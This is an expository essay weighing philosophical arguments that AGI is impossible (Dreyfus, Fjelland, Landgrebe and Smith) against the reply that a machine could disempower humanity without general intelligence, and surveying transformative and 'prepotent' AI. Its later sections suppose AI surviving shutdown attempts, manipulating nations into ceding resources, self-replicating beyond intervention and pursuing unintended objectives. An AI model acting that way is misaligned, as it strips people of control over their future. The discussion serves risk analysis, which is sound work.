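# Catastrophic AI capability without human-like general intelligence

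## Why do some philosophers think machines can never take power from us?

The impossibility critics of artificial intelligence (AI) are philosophers and scientists who argue that no machine can, even in principle, acquire human general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus made this argument famous in the 1960s and 1970s. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) revived it against newer kinds of AI. The most ambitious version is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), the second edition of a 2022 book, which keeps the core argument unchanged. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will never take power from humanity because general machine intelligence is impossible.

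Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the whole range of problems people can handle. Definitions vary, and Landgrebe and Smith's appears below. Narrow AI is competent only in a limited set of tasks. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, gives the example of chess programs, which can neither see nor solve algebra problems; an AGI would do most or all such tasks in a coordinated way. Disempowerment is the lasting loss, by nearly all humans, of the power to steer their collective future. It could happen without war or deaths. The claim that AGI is impossible is different from the claim that disempowerment by machines is impossible, and among the critics discussed here, only Landgrebe and Smith argue from the first to the second.

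### Dreyfus: no body, no childhood, no culture

According to Fjelland, the philosopher Dreyfus came to AI more or less by accident. The Rand Corporation, an American research institute and an important centre of early AI work, hired him as a consultant in 1964. A year later he submitted a report titled "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The leaders of Rand's AI project thought it was nonsense and argued against publishing it. After Rand released it, it became the most requested report in the institute's history, and Dreyfus expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

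AI researchers of that period mostly wrote explicit rules for computers to follow. Dreyfus thought they had taken over an assumption, which he traced to Plato, that nothing counts as knowledge unless someone can state it. He countered with what the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. Polanyi's best example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and so stays upright by following a series of small curves. For a given angle of unbalance, the curvature of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this law, and learning it would not make them ride better.

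If people cannot put a large part of what they know into words, programmers cannot write it into a program. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made this argument against expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgement of, say, a doctor making a diagnosis. On their account, beginners follow explicit rules but stop relying on them as they become experts. When experts try to explain what they do, they usually fall back to a lower level of performance, and a programmer who records their explanation captures only that lower level.

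Another part of Dreyfus's argument concerns where tacit knowledge comes from. He had worked on Martin Heidegger, who held that people can have the concept of a hammer or a chair only because they grow up in a culture and handle such things. A computer has no body, childhood or cultural practice, so Dreyfus concluded that it could not acquire intelligence at all.

### Fjelland: computers are not in the world

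Neural networks seemed to make half of this argument obsolete. A neural network is a program that adjusts itself on examples, so nobody has to state the rules it ends up using. In 2016 AlphaGo, which uses neural networks, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which expert players often rely on intuition alone and can say only that a position has "good shape". Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo showed computers can handle tacit knowledge. He objects instead that AlphaGo mastered an idealised setting, like the world of mathematical physics, while Dreyfus had in mind the world in which people live.

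Fjelland's main support is an argument about cause and effect. Correlation is symmetrical but causation is not, so no number of correlations can by themselves show which of two things causes the other. To find out, someone has to intervene. His example is John Snow, a physician in London during a cholera epidemic around 1850. Snow found a correlation between water supply and cholera deaths. One company drew its water from a polluted part of the Thames, and its customers suffered 315 deaths per 10,000 households, against 37 for a rival company's customers. Snow then intervened by sealing a water pump that he suspected, and the epidemic ended.

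Fjelland borrows from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, who proposed in *The Book of Why* (2018) that a machine should have to answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old child does. They thought machines failed because they lacked a model of reality. Fjelland finds this explanation too shallow, since any model, including a person's, depicts only simplified aspects of reality. He thinks machines fail fundamentally because computers have no bodies with which to act, and are therefore "not in the world".

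Some of Fjelland's evidence predates ChatGPT and has aged. He tested Mitsuku, a chatbot that had repeatedly won an annual prize for the most human-like conversation, and found that it dismissed a question about shaking hands as dumb but could not explain why. His thesis does not depend on such tests, because it is a claim about what is possible in principle. He argues that nothing can have human-like intelligence, meaning intelligence as general as ours and with our kind of understanding, unless it has grown up, belongs to a culture and can act in the world. He also holds that advances in narrow AI are not advances in AGI, so he would not see a long run of narrow successes as evidence against his thesis.

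Fjelland warns in his paper that people who overrate computers and underrate human skill will replace something that works well with something inferior. He offers no reassurance about safety.

### Landgrebe and Smith: the argument from complex systems

Landgrebe founded a German AI company and has a background in medicine, biochemistry and mathematics. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Like Dreyfus, they draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, but their central argument is about mathematics.

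Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible covers a fairly broad range of machines. An anonymous reader quotes their definition of AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). An AI qualifies if its intelligence is "either equivalent to or greater than that of human beings", or if it is "able to cope with problems that arise in the world" around us about as adequately as people do. The second criterion doesn't require the machine to be humanlike inside, so their claim also rules out a device that copes this well but works nothing like a human mind.

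Their first premise is that to build a machine that does what some system does, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves, because computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement such models. The model has to be "adequate and synoptic". *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) explains this as making predictions accurate enough to be reliable in the context that calls for them. Landgrebe and Smith call a system that permits such models a logic system. Examples include a computer and a nuclear reactor under normal operation, but not a reactor that is out of control.

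The second premise is that the human brain, or rather the whole human organism in its surroundings, belongs to the other class, the complex systems. "Complex" here does not mean complicated: a program with billions of parameters is very complicated and still a logic system. Complex systems have seven characteristic properties, and having even one of them is enough to make a system complex. Everyday cases give the idea:

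1. *Evolutionary character.* The system brings forth new kinds of elements. A living language keeps gaining words and uses that no earlier record of it contains.
2. *Element-dependent interactions.* What the parts do to each other depends on which parts they are. A drug may bind to one protein in a cell and leave the next one alone.
3. *Force overlay.* Several forces act at once and interfere with each other, as gravity, drag and gusts of wind do on a falling leaf.
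4. *Non-ergodicity.* Averages do not reveal how a single history will go. In a bottle of water at perfect rest every particle is, over time, equally likely to be anywhere; Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, point out that heating or shaking the bottle puts an end to this.
5. *Drivenness.* Energy from outside keeps the system away from equilibrium. An animal has to eat.
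6. *Context dependence.* The surroundings alter the behaviour. The right length for a pause in conversation differs between a memorial dinner and a cocktail party.
7. *Deterministic chaos.* Tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails, even though the laws are strict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings in this way.

Their third premise is that nobody can model such systems well enough to engineer a copy. Their main argument for it is non-ergodicity, which means that the average across a group doesn't predict what happens to one member over time. Landgrebe and Smith take a simple case from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so across a large crowd of gamblers mean wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single gambler who wins and loses about equally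 often loses about 5% a round, because the typical factor per round is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or roughly 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, after a hundred rounds the mean is above $13,000, but the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

The gamble can be worked out on a pocket calculator, so non-ergodicity alone does not put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say so too, and call the gamble a toy example. They hold that real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that would make a model possible.

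Landgrebe and Smith then apply the point to machine learning. A learning program searches for the function with the smallest average error on its training examples. That average is a reliable guide to the function's error on future cases only if the training cases and future cases come from one fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour has no fixed distribution. Each remark in a conversation depends on those before it, and after a few exchanges the possible continuations outnumber the stars in the galaxy. A small error in training therefore doesn't guarantee a small error on future cases. People can nevertheless respond suitably to situations that nothing has prepared them for, and Landgrebe and Smith call this ability intelligence.

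They conclude from the three premises that AGI is impossible for "a priori reasons of mathematics", and that better data or faster hardware would therefore not help. They liken AGI to a perpetual motion machine. In a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), they also rule out a machine that would rival the cognitive performance of a crow.

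Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists, and they do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, the parameters and the starting state. For one brain, that would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information. The anonymous reviewer at Astral Codex Ten supports them with a simpler example. Biologists have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of a roundworm but, the reviewer wrote in 2023, still could not model its behaviour.

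Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, and they expect narrow AI to change working life a great deal. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that machines can partly emulate a mind, in the way that a forecast partly emulates the weather. They use "narrow" more broadly than most people do. They apply it even to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, despite the range of subjects these models cover, because in their view the models can respond only within what their training material contains.

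Landgrebe and Smith are also unconvinced by high test scores. They argue that many of the standard tests are flawed and that developers' training data often contain the answers. They acknowledge that flawed tests do not prove their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

Other philosophers and computer scientists dispute the premises. Rapaport objects that the argument shows at most that AGI is impossible with current mathematics, because it covers only the known types of model. He also thinks an AI could match what people do without copying how the brain does it, and that it need not match them perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, because no usable model is available at any level of exactness. Smith said in the University at Buffalo release that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention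 of the calculus. That sounds closer to Rapaport's reading than to a claim that AGI is impossible a priori, though Landgrebe sees no sign of such a revolution.

### The step from impossibility to safety

The book's argument begins with what engineers can build but quickly becomes one about safety, in steps that Rapaport reconstructs with page numbers. The thesis on page xi is that an AGI is impossible. If no machine can equal human intelligence, then none can exceed it either, so the conclusion on page 3 is that "The Singularity is impossible". The claim on page 11 is that "machines will not inherit the earth", and on the cover it is that they will never rule the world.

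Much depends on the word "Singularity". Rapaport uses it for the point at which an AGI exceeds human-level intelligence. In that sense the Singularity is impossible if AGI is, and no further argument is necessary. The University at Buffalo release defines it as the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. That is close to disempowerment, and its impossibility does not follow from the impossibility of AGI unless one adds that only a machine with general intelligence could get out of human control. (The release gives a second reason in passing, that a machine can have no will, which is a separate argument.)

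Landgrebe and Smith make the same transition in the 2026 restatement. They answer the popular fear that evil, hyperintelligent AI systems will "switch off" mankind by claiming that AGI is impossible. That claim is relevant to this particular fear, because the systems as described are more intelligent than people, but it doesn't address dangerous systems that fall short of AGI.

The missing premise could be that taking power over people requires dealing with them in an open world full of new situations, and with societies that are complex systems. A machine that could do this about as well as people would meet the second part of the philosophers' definition of AGI. If the premise is true, the impossibility of AGI would rule out a machine takeover.

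## How does the capability reply work, and what does it deny?

With the missing premise in place, the critics' argument takes three lines:

1. Only a machine with human-like general intelligence could disempower humanity.
2. No machine can have human-like general intelligence.
3. So no machine will ever disempower humanity.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts (1) and (2) must accept (3). The capability reply rejects premise (1). On this view, taking power requires competences such as breaking into computer networks, persuading people, doing science or planning against opponents, and a machine might have enough of these without a mind like ours. Someone who gives this reply can accept premise (2), agreeing at least for argument's sake with Dreyfus about bodies and with Landgrebe and Smith about complex systems, and still deny that this makes people safe.

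The reply refutes premise (1) if even one possible kind of machine could take power without human-like general intelligence. This removes a guarantee of safety, but leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine and what it would then do.

Landgrebe and Smith seem to have adopted premise (1) from the people they were answering. The University at Buffalo release opens with Elon Musk, who said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years on its way to becoming "an immortal dictator". In this forecast, AI surpasses human intelligence before it takes power. If that were the only way a machine could take power, showing that machines can't surpass human intelligence would be enough to show that they can't rule us. But Musk's forecast describes only one route to power and gives no reason to think there are no others.

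### Fjelland: impossible, but not therefore safe

Fjelland accepts the critics' premise (2) but rejects their conclusion. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (2024), he endorses Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI, then asks whether ruling the world requires general intelligence. He begins by joking, about the politicians of the last decade, that nobody can exclude the possibility that idiots may rule the world. He then drops the point, which doesn't refute premise (1). Even a foolish politician can hold a conversation, recognise an ally and react to a surprise, which by the critics' standards puts him far above any machine.

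Fjelland's serious argument uses "rule" in a looser sense. He worries about technological determinism, the belief that inventions come whether people want them or not. He cites Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, who holds that technological progress is inevitable and that people have a moral obligation to increase technology. Fjelland says many leading figures in Silicon Valley share this outlook, and he concludes that computers may rule the world without general intelligence. Presumably his reasoning is that people who believe they cannot steer a technology will stop trying. The harms he has in mind, which include machine-made propaganda, surveillance and the loss of human skills, do not require a machine with a mind. He does not expect a revolt like the one in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play in which the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" for a machine. (The play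 fits premise (1) rather well, because its rebels are led by a few robots with more intelligence than the rest.)

Fjelland calls the book important and brilliant, and thinks its authors could easily fix it. They would have to change the title, remove the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear* and cut the last page. On that page they say the main challenge ahead is finding new work for people whose jobs machines have taken, and they are confident that new occupations will appear.

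Landgrebe and Smith agree with him that relying on software can erode skills, such as map reading among drivers. They leave such effects out of the book because it is only about whether people can create intelligence. All technologies change human culture, they say, and they prefer to leave criticism of such changes to others. They add that most people behave in stereotyped ways anyway, so a new device only moves the habit "from the rosary to the iPhone". They do not address his question about what ruling the world requires. If the book covers only the creation of intelligence, they cannot promise that machines will never rule the world unless they also argue for premise (1).

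Fjelland's position shows that a person can consistently believe AGI is impossible and still fear machines. It is less useful against premise (1) if "disempower" means that a machine takes power from people who resist, because he doesn't think this will happen.

### Four ways to be unlike a human

"Human-like" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If premise (2) means that nobody can copy the brain, while premise (1) means that only a machine as competent as a person could take power, the conclusion does not follow. "Not human-like" can mean at least four things, and each makes premise (1) a different claim.

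| "Not human-like" means | For example | Premise (1) then claims that |
|---|---|---|
| Another mechanism | An aeroplane flies without flapping its wings | only a machine that works as a brain works could disempower humanity |
| Another range of abilities | A dog can follow a scent but cannot read a map | only a machine whose strengths and weaknesses match a person's could |
| Fewer abilities | A chess program plays chess and does nothing else | only a machine with all or nearly all human abilities could |
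| No inner life | A thermostat regulates a room but feels no cold | only a machine that understands, feels or wills could |

A single machine can differ from people in several of these ways. AlphaGo, for example, does not work like a brain, has only one ability, and presumably feels nothing.

The assumptions behind the capability reply vary with how much of premise (2) one grants. If one grants that nobody can copy the brain, the reply works only if a machine could gain power by some other mechanism. If one also grants that no machine will ever handle as wide a range of situations as people do, it works only if a different or smaller set of abilities would be enough to gain power.

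Many critics deny that machines can have an inner life. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* gives three reasons why computational AI will keep failing to replicate human mentality, one of which is that computers lack phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. Someone who gives the capability reply can accept this, because a program that empties a bank's accounts does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. Inner life would matter only if a machine needed it to perform well or, as Landgrebe and Smith maintain, needed a will to seek power.

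### Does a machine have to copy the mind?

Rapaport's main objection requires only that the machine use a different mechanism from a person's. Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. Suppose a function *f* describes some part of what a person does by pairing each situation with a response. A machine simulates the person in this respect if it computes *f* by any method. It emulates the person if it also uses the same algorithm, and perhaps even the same data structures. For example, two programs that alphabetize a list of names by different steps simulate each other because they produce the same list, but neither emulates the other.

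Landgrebe and Smith maintain that only a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system" could produce human-level intelligence. Rapaport sees no reason to accept this, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Human ability also varies, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. For self-driving cars, he thinks the important question is whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and he doubts that anyone needs a mathematical proof of their safety.

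Landgrebe and Smith answer that Rapaport is attacking an argument they never made. They read him as attributing to them the argument that only a perfect emulation of the human mind could be an AGI, that a perfect emulation is impossible, and that AGI is therefore impossible. They say their case doesn't use the premise about perfection, which they attribute to Rapaport's fascination with the idea, having counted 33 uses of "perfection" and related words in his essay. They claim instead that nobody can model a complex system well enough to be useful to an engineer. Their example is a parrot that meets a new situation while looking for food and masters it without trial and error. Nobody understands how the parrot does this, so in their view nobody has any idea how to emulate it, even roughly.

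Rapaport takes the demand for exactness from the book, quoting a passage which says that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that is to replace people in complex tasks in natural environments. Still, Landgrebe and Smith are entitled to say what their argument depends on, and if no usable model exists, it makes little difference whether the missing model would have been perfect. But their answer does not address the distinction between emulation and simulation. Perhaps nobody will ever know how the parrot finds its food, but an engineer whose machine reaches the same food by another method does not need to know.

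Most of this is an objection to premise (2), since a machine that matched people by other means would still be an AGI. Rapaport addresses premise (1) only in a parenthesis. Landgrebe and Smith had said that a machine with an inadequate model of language would make mistakes such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or missing a pun. Rapaport replies that an AGI with these failings might still "rule the world". Rapaport assumes here that a machine could lack some human abilities and still take power, which makes the remark a version of the capability reply.

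Simon also starts from mechanism, comparing AI with the SP-1200, a 1980s electronic drum machine that forced beats onto a fixed grid and could not reproduce the tiny irregularities of a human drummer. He says a sceptic who claimed that nobody could make music with such a crude instrument would have to show that those irregularities are essential to music, since they may only be typical of human drumming. In the same way, he argues, a machine could have human-level intelligence without strictly human intelligence.

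Simon argues in his conclusion that upper limits on how well any computational intelligence can cope with its environment would not rule out one that outdoes us at a wide range of tasks that bring power. He adds, "just ask the chimpanzees". Humans cannot say whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, and few of them beat the stock market, but these failings have not protected chimpanzees from us.

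This version of the reply requires the machine to work by a different mechanism and allows its range of abilities to differ too. The machine need not be narrow, because Simon speaks of a wide range of tasks. He doesn't grant premise (2), since he thinks AGI may well be possible, but his point about limits would hold even if he did.

Landgrebe and Smith misquote the aside as "just as the chimpanzees" and take Simon to mean that chimpanzees outperform people. They agree that chimpanzees do so in many tasks and that computers do too, but object that a computer can never have a will. Apart from that objection, they accept half of what Simon needs for his argument, which is that computers can outperform people without being intelligent in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. The other half, that computers can outperform people in tasks that bring power, remains an open question.

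The anonymous reviewer at Astral Codex Ten describes much simpler machines, which could have far fewer abilities than a person and no inner life. Software already mediates a growing share of people's affairs, and the reviewer points out that nobody needs AGI to create decision loops that run faster than people can manage, or to remove civilisation's safety margins. Like Fjelland's version, this one is about people losing control of a system, which could happen without any machine defeating them.

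### Capability without intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith themselves supply the most useful example for the reply. They accept that AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but deny that this makes it the more intelligent player, because in their view it cannot solve new kinds of problems. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations and, following the German philosopher Max Scheler, they require that the response come suddenly, without trial and error.

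This definition covers how a creature arrives at its response as well as how good the response is. AlphaGo became strong partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error on an enormous scale. By Scheler's standard, no number of victories obtained this way would make AlphaGo intelligent, but it still beat Lee Sedol in their match.

The capability reply depends only on this gap between capability and intelligence. If Go is replaced with an activity that brings power, such as breaking into networks, the result is a machine that is better than people at that activity. Landgrebe and Smith would deny that the machine had any intelligence, and the reply doesn't dispute their use of the word.

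In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grading scheme that makes a similar separation, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* It has six levels: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. They also classed systems as narrow or general, and looked at what an AI demonstrably does rather than how it does it. A system can therefore be both superhuman and narrow. Morris's group speaks of levels of intelligence where Landgrebe and Smith would speak of capability, but the choice of word doesn't affect how well the machine performs.

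Go, however, is an easy case because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can practice against itself millions of times. Nobody can rehearse a coup or a peace negotiation that way. AlphaGo therefore shows that, in one closed setting, a program can have capability without intelligence, as Landgrebe and Smith understand those terms. It gives little evidence about activities in which opponents can change the rules.

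### Would any machine that could take power be an AGI by definition?

A critic can try to save premise (1) without disputing any of this. The second arm of Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI, the coping arm, concerns only how well a machine deals with the problems of the human world. A machine that outwitted governments, survived every attempt to switch it off and kept control for good would have coped with some of the hardest of those problems, and better than the people who opposed it. By the coping arm it would be an AGI, whatever went on inside it. On this reading premise (1) can have no counterexample, because any machine that could disempower humanity would count as an AGI for that reason.

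This makes premise (1) true by definition, so the argument now depends entirely on premise (2). That premise must now be that no machine of any kind can perform well enough to disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can copy a human mind, and is almost the conclusion itself. Someone in 1890 could similarly have defined a bird as anything that flies as well as a bird, then argued from the complexity of feathers and muscles that nobody would ever build one. The definition would be acceptable, but the argument would apply only to machines that flew the way birds do.

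The rescue is also hard to reconcile with other claims Landgrebe and Smith make. They classify even large language models as narrow AI, despite the models' breadth, and Rapaport notes that the book argues against AGI, not narrow AI. So a machine could be competent in many fields, including dangerous ones, and still count as narrow AI, whose possibility the book does not dispute. And a machine that coped with the human world through trial and error would be an AGI by the coping arm but would have no intelligence by Scheler's standard.

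A critic might answer that the coping arm requires a machine to cope with most of the problems people face. Landgrebe and Smith's examples support this reading. They say it is impossible to engineer a machine that takes care of young children in a playground or counters a heckler with a witty riposte. If AGI means a machine that can do all such things, premise (2) is easier to defend. But premise (1) is then no longer true by definition, since a machine that can't look after children might still be able to take power. The critic would have to show that a machine can't have the dangerous abilities without the others.

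This is plausible for some abilities. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI. If persuading people takes mastery of language in their demanding sense, a machine that could gain power through persuasion would have to be an AGI, and the heckler is a fair test. It is much less clear that a machine needs such mastery to break into a network or design a weapon.

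Part of the mathematics still applies once premise (2) is about performance. The argument that low error in training guarantees nothing about future cases holds for any learning program, whether or not it copies the brain. But that doesn't show that a program will fail. It might handle many new cases well even though nobody could have proved in advance that it would.

In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars have the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. That standard makes sense for a car, but a machine can be dangerous without meeting it. A plan with many steps would still fail, though, if the machine made mistakes too often. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests that the complexity argument may count against AI alignment, the project of making AI systems do what people intend, and not against AI itself, since people often build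 things they don't understand.

Landgrebe's own account of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, offers some evidence for each side. He compares designing networks like it to alchemy, because engineers try different data and architectures until something works. So engineers can obtain a capability before they have a theory of how to produce it. He also reports that AlphaFold performs excellently on proteins related to ones whose structure is already known, and worse on families with no known structure. We would expect this kind of weakness if Landgrebe and Smith are right about novelty.

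Landgrebe and Smith make the claim about performance explicitly in the description of their book's second edition, where they reject "systems that are more powerful than humans" as impossible. They say such a system already exists for Go, so they must mean power over some wider field. They would then have to say how wide that field is, and how well a machine would have to handle new situations in it before people lost control of their future. Their definition of AGI and their mathematics don't specify either.

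## Can the danger be defined by effects instead of by kinds of mind?

A dangerous AI can be defined by what it would do to the world, without settling how broad its abilities are or how closely it resembles a person. Several writers on AI risk define their subject this way. In the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI*, "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to what an AI can do, while "transformative AI" refers to how it affects humanity's well-being through the economy, state power or international security.

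A definition of this kind suits the capability reply, but it doesn't show that any machine could have the effect.

### Transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a change as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. He had to judge how much attention AI deserved from his employer, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, so he started from the size of the possible impact. In its work on US policy, the organisation had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought AI called for a larger yardstick and chose the most significant developments in history that he could think of.

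This leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- *Automated science.* AI systems could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a change.
- *Automated work.* AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
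- *AI-centred technology.* Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something else built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a change.

The first two require only that AI could do the work. In practice, systems able to do science alone might work alongside human scientists and make faster progress that way. Karnofsky mentions unaided research only to mark a clear difference from the AI of 2016. He also says neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that fits the detailed one would quite likely fit the rough one.

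Karnofsky deliberately leaves consciousness and emotions out of his definition of transformative AI. He also allows that such AI may lack many human abilities, because its impact might come from a few domains where it outperforms people. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments. Another speeds up progress in a few very important areas of science but is limited everywhere else. A third makes surveillance far cheaper by interpreting data that people would otherwise have to go through, though he isn't sure this change would be large enough to count. He wanted to include such cases partly because their risks might differ from those of a superintelligence and still be serious. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because it could be developed in many ways, not all of which require copying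 most of what a human brain does.

The three descriptions differ, however, in how close they are to AGI. A machine that could do the tasks in most full-time jobs would have to deal with patients, customers and schoolchildren, and Landgrebe and Smith would say that their mathematics rules it out. They would probably say the same of unaided science, since researchers keep running into situations that nothing has prepared them for. But a surveillance program that finds one face in a million hours of video is narrow AI by anybody's definition, including theirs. So even if the critics are right about AGI, their argument counts against automated work and perhaps automated science, but not against AI-centred technology.

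Transformative AI need not be harmful. The industrial revolution raised living standards enormously, and AI might do the same while people remained in charge. But as Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, AI progress that disempowered all humans would certainly count as transformative. Disempowerment is one of many possible transformations, so evidence that AI will transform the world is not by itself evidence that people will lose control of it.

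Readers also tended to underestimate the size of the change. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reports that most people misunderstood the definition. He suspects that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was partly to blame, because people who use the phrase usually mean something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

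Muehlhauser adds in a footnote that a transformation may be more or less "locked in" long before it happens. He thinks the impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it was still to come. This makes the definition less useful as a warning, because the decisive developments could be over before the six measures had changed much.

### Levels of transformation

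Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compare four existing definitions of transformative AI and find all of them ambiguous. One, for example, includes the phrase "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" with no standard for what counts as radical. They propose that every genuine transformation involves practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, and nuclear weapons qualify because the knowledge of how to build them has permanently changed the calculations of great powers.

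Irreversible changes then differ in how much of life they affect and how extreme they are, which gives three levels.

| Level | What changes for good | Historical comparison | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance or drone swarms, without further technical advances |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by talking to them; programs that learn from recorded data to make decisions |
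| Radically transformative | As above, and enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most paid work, or a large part of science |

Karnofsky's rough definition corresponds only to the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't think even that level requires a single human-level intelligence, since many separate services might together do most of the work.

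Nuclear weapons are the most useful comparison for the capability reply. They have few uses and no intelligence, yet they changed the balance of power among states. They did not take power from people altogether, because governments decide when to use them. A narrow technology can therefore change who has power over whom without holding any power itself.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also note that surveillance may be able to irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments suppress dissent, but that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. The same software could be transformative in one country and an annoyance in another. A definition by effects therefore picks out a machine together with the people and institutions around it, rather than a type of machine.

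### PASTA and prepotent AI

A later proposal, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), comes closer to naming a cause. It describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky wants to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI, and argues that something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

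PASTA may be one system or a collection of systems. Karnofsky imagines some AIs that write papers, others that check those papers for errors or original ideas, and "manager" AIs that divide up the work. He expects companies would develop many of these for commercial reasons, until a set of them could do all the research work that used to require a person.

Karnofsky expects the effect to come from a feedback loop. Today the number of human minds limits the rate of innovation, and there is a limit to how fast the human population can grow. AI systems that do research could be copied and run at different speeds, and some of their ideas would be about how to make more or better such systems, which would then have more ideas. Karnofsky thinks it would be enough for the systems to be as good as people at making more such systems, without any of them redesigning itself into something superhuman.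 One danger he sees is that the systems might have acquired objectives that nobody intended. The other is that people might use what the systems invented, such as new bioweapons, for their own purposes.

Karnofsky defines PASTA without specifying how large the speed-up has to be. Automating all the human steps might double the pace of research or multiply it a hundredfold, depending on how much of the delay comes from things like slow experiments and scarce materials. The claim that PASTA would cause an explosion in scientific progress therefore needs separate support. PASTA is also less narrow than Karnofsky's contrast with AGI suggests. It need not be able to comfort a child or make a joke, but it would have to automate "all of the human activities" in science, and there are many of them.

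Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define a concept much closer to disempowerment. They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if its deployment would meet two conditions:

1. It would transform the human habitat, which for now is the Earth, at least as much as humanity has transformed it so far.
2. No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Changing what form the transformation takes does not count as stopping it.

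The first condition is roughly Karnofsky's, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that nobody can stop. The second is stricter than practical irreversibility, because it requires that humanity couldn't stop the AI even if everyone agreed to. Electricity doesn't meet this condition. No single group can abolish it, but all of humanity could agree to switch it off, whatever the consequences.

The definition does not refer to a mind. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. They avoid starting from "superintelligence" because an AI could be dangerous without all the competences that idea includes, and prefer to look for "minimum viable existential risks". Two of their three examples of capabilities that might make AI prepotent are technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of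 the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals, and social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

Landgrebe and Smith would say that both of these require general intelligence. The remaining example, replication speed, is harder for them to dismiss. An AI that copied itself and consumed physical resources too fast for anyone to intervene would be prepotent even if it could do little else. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that destroys a large organism as a side effect of using the organism's cells to copy itself. The virus isn't more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only has to get past the immune system, which is a "domain-specific problem".

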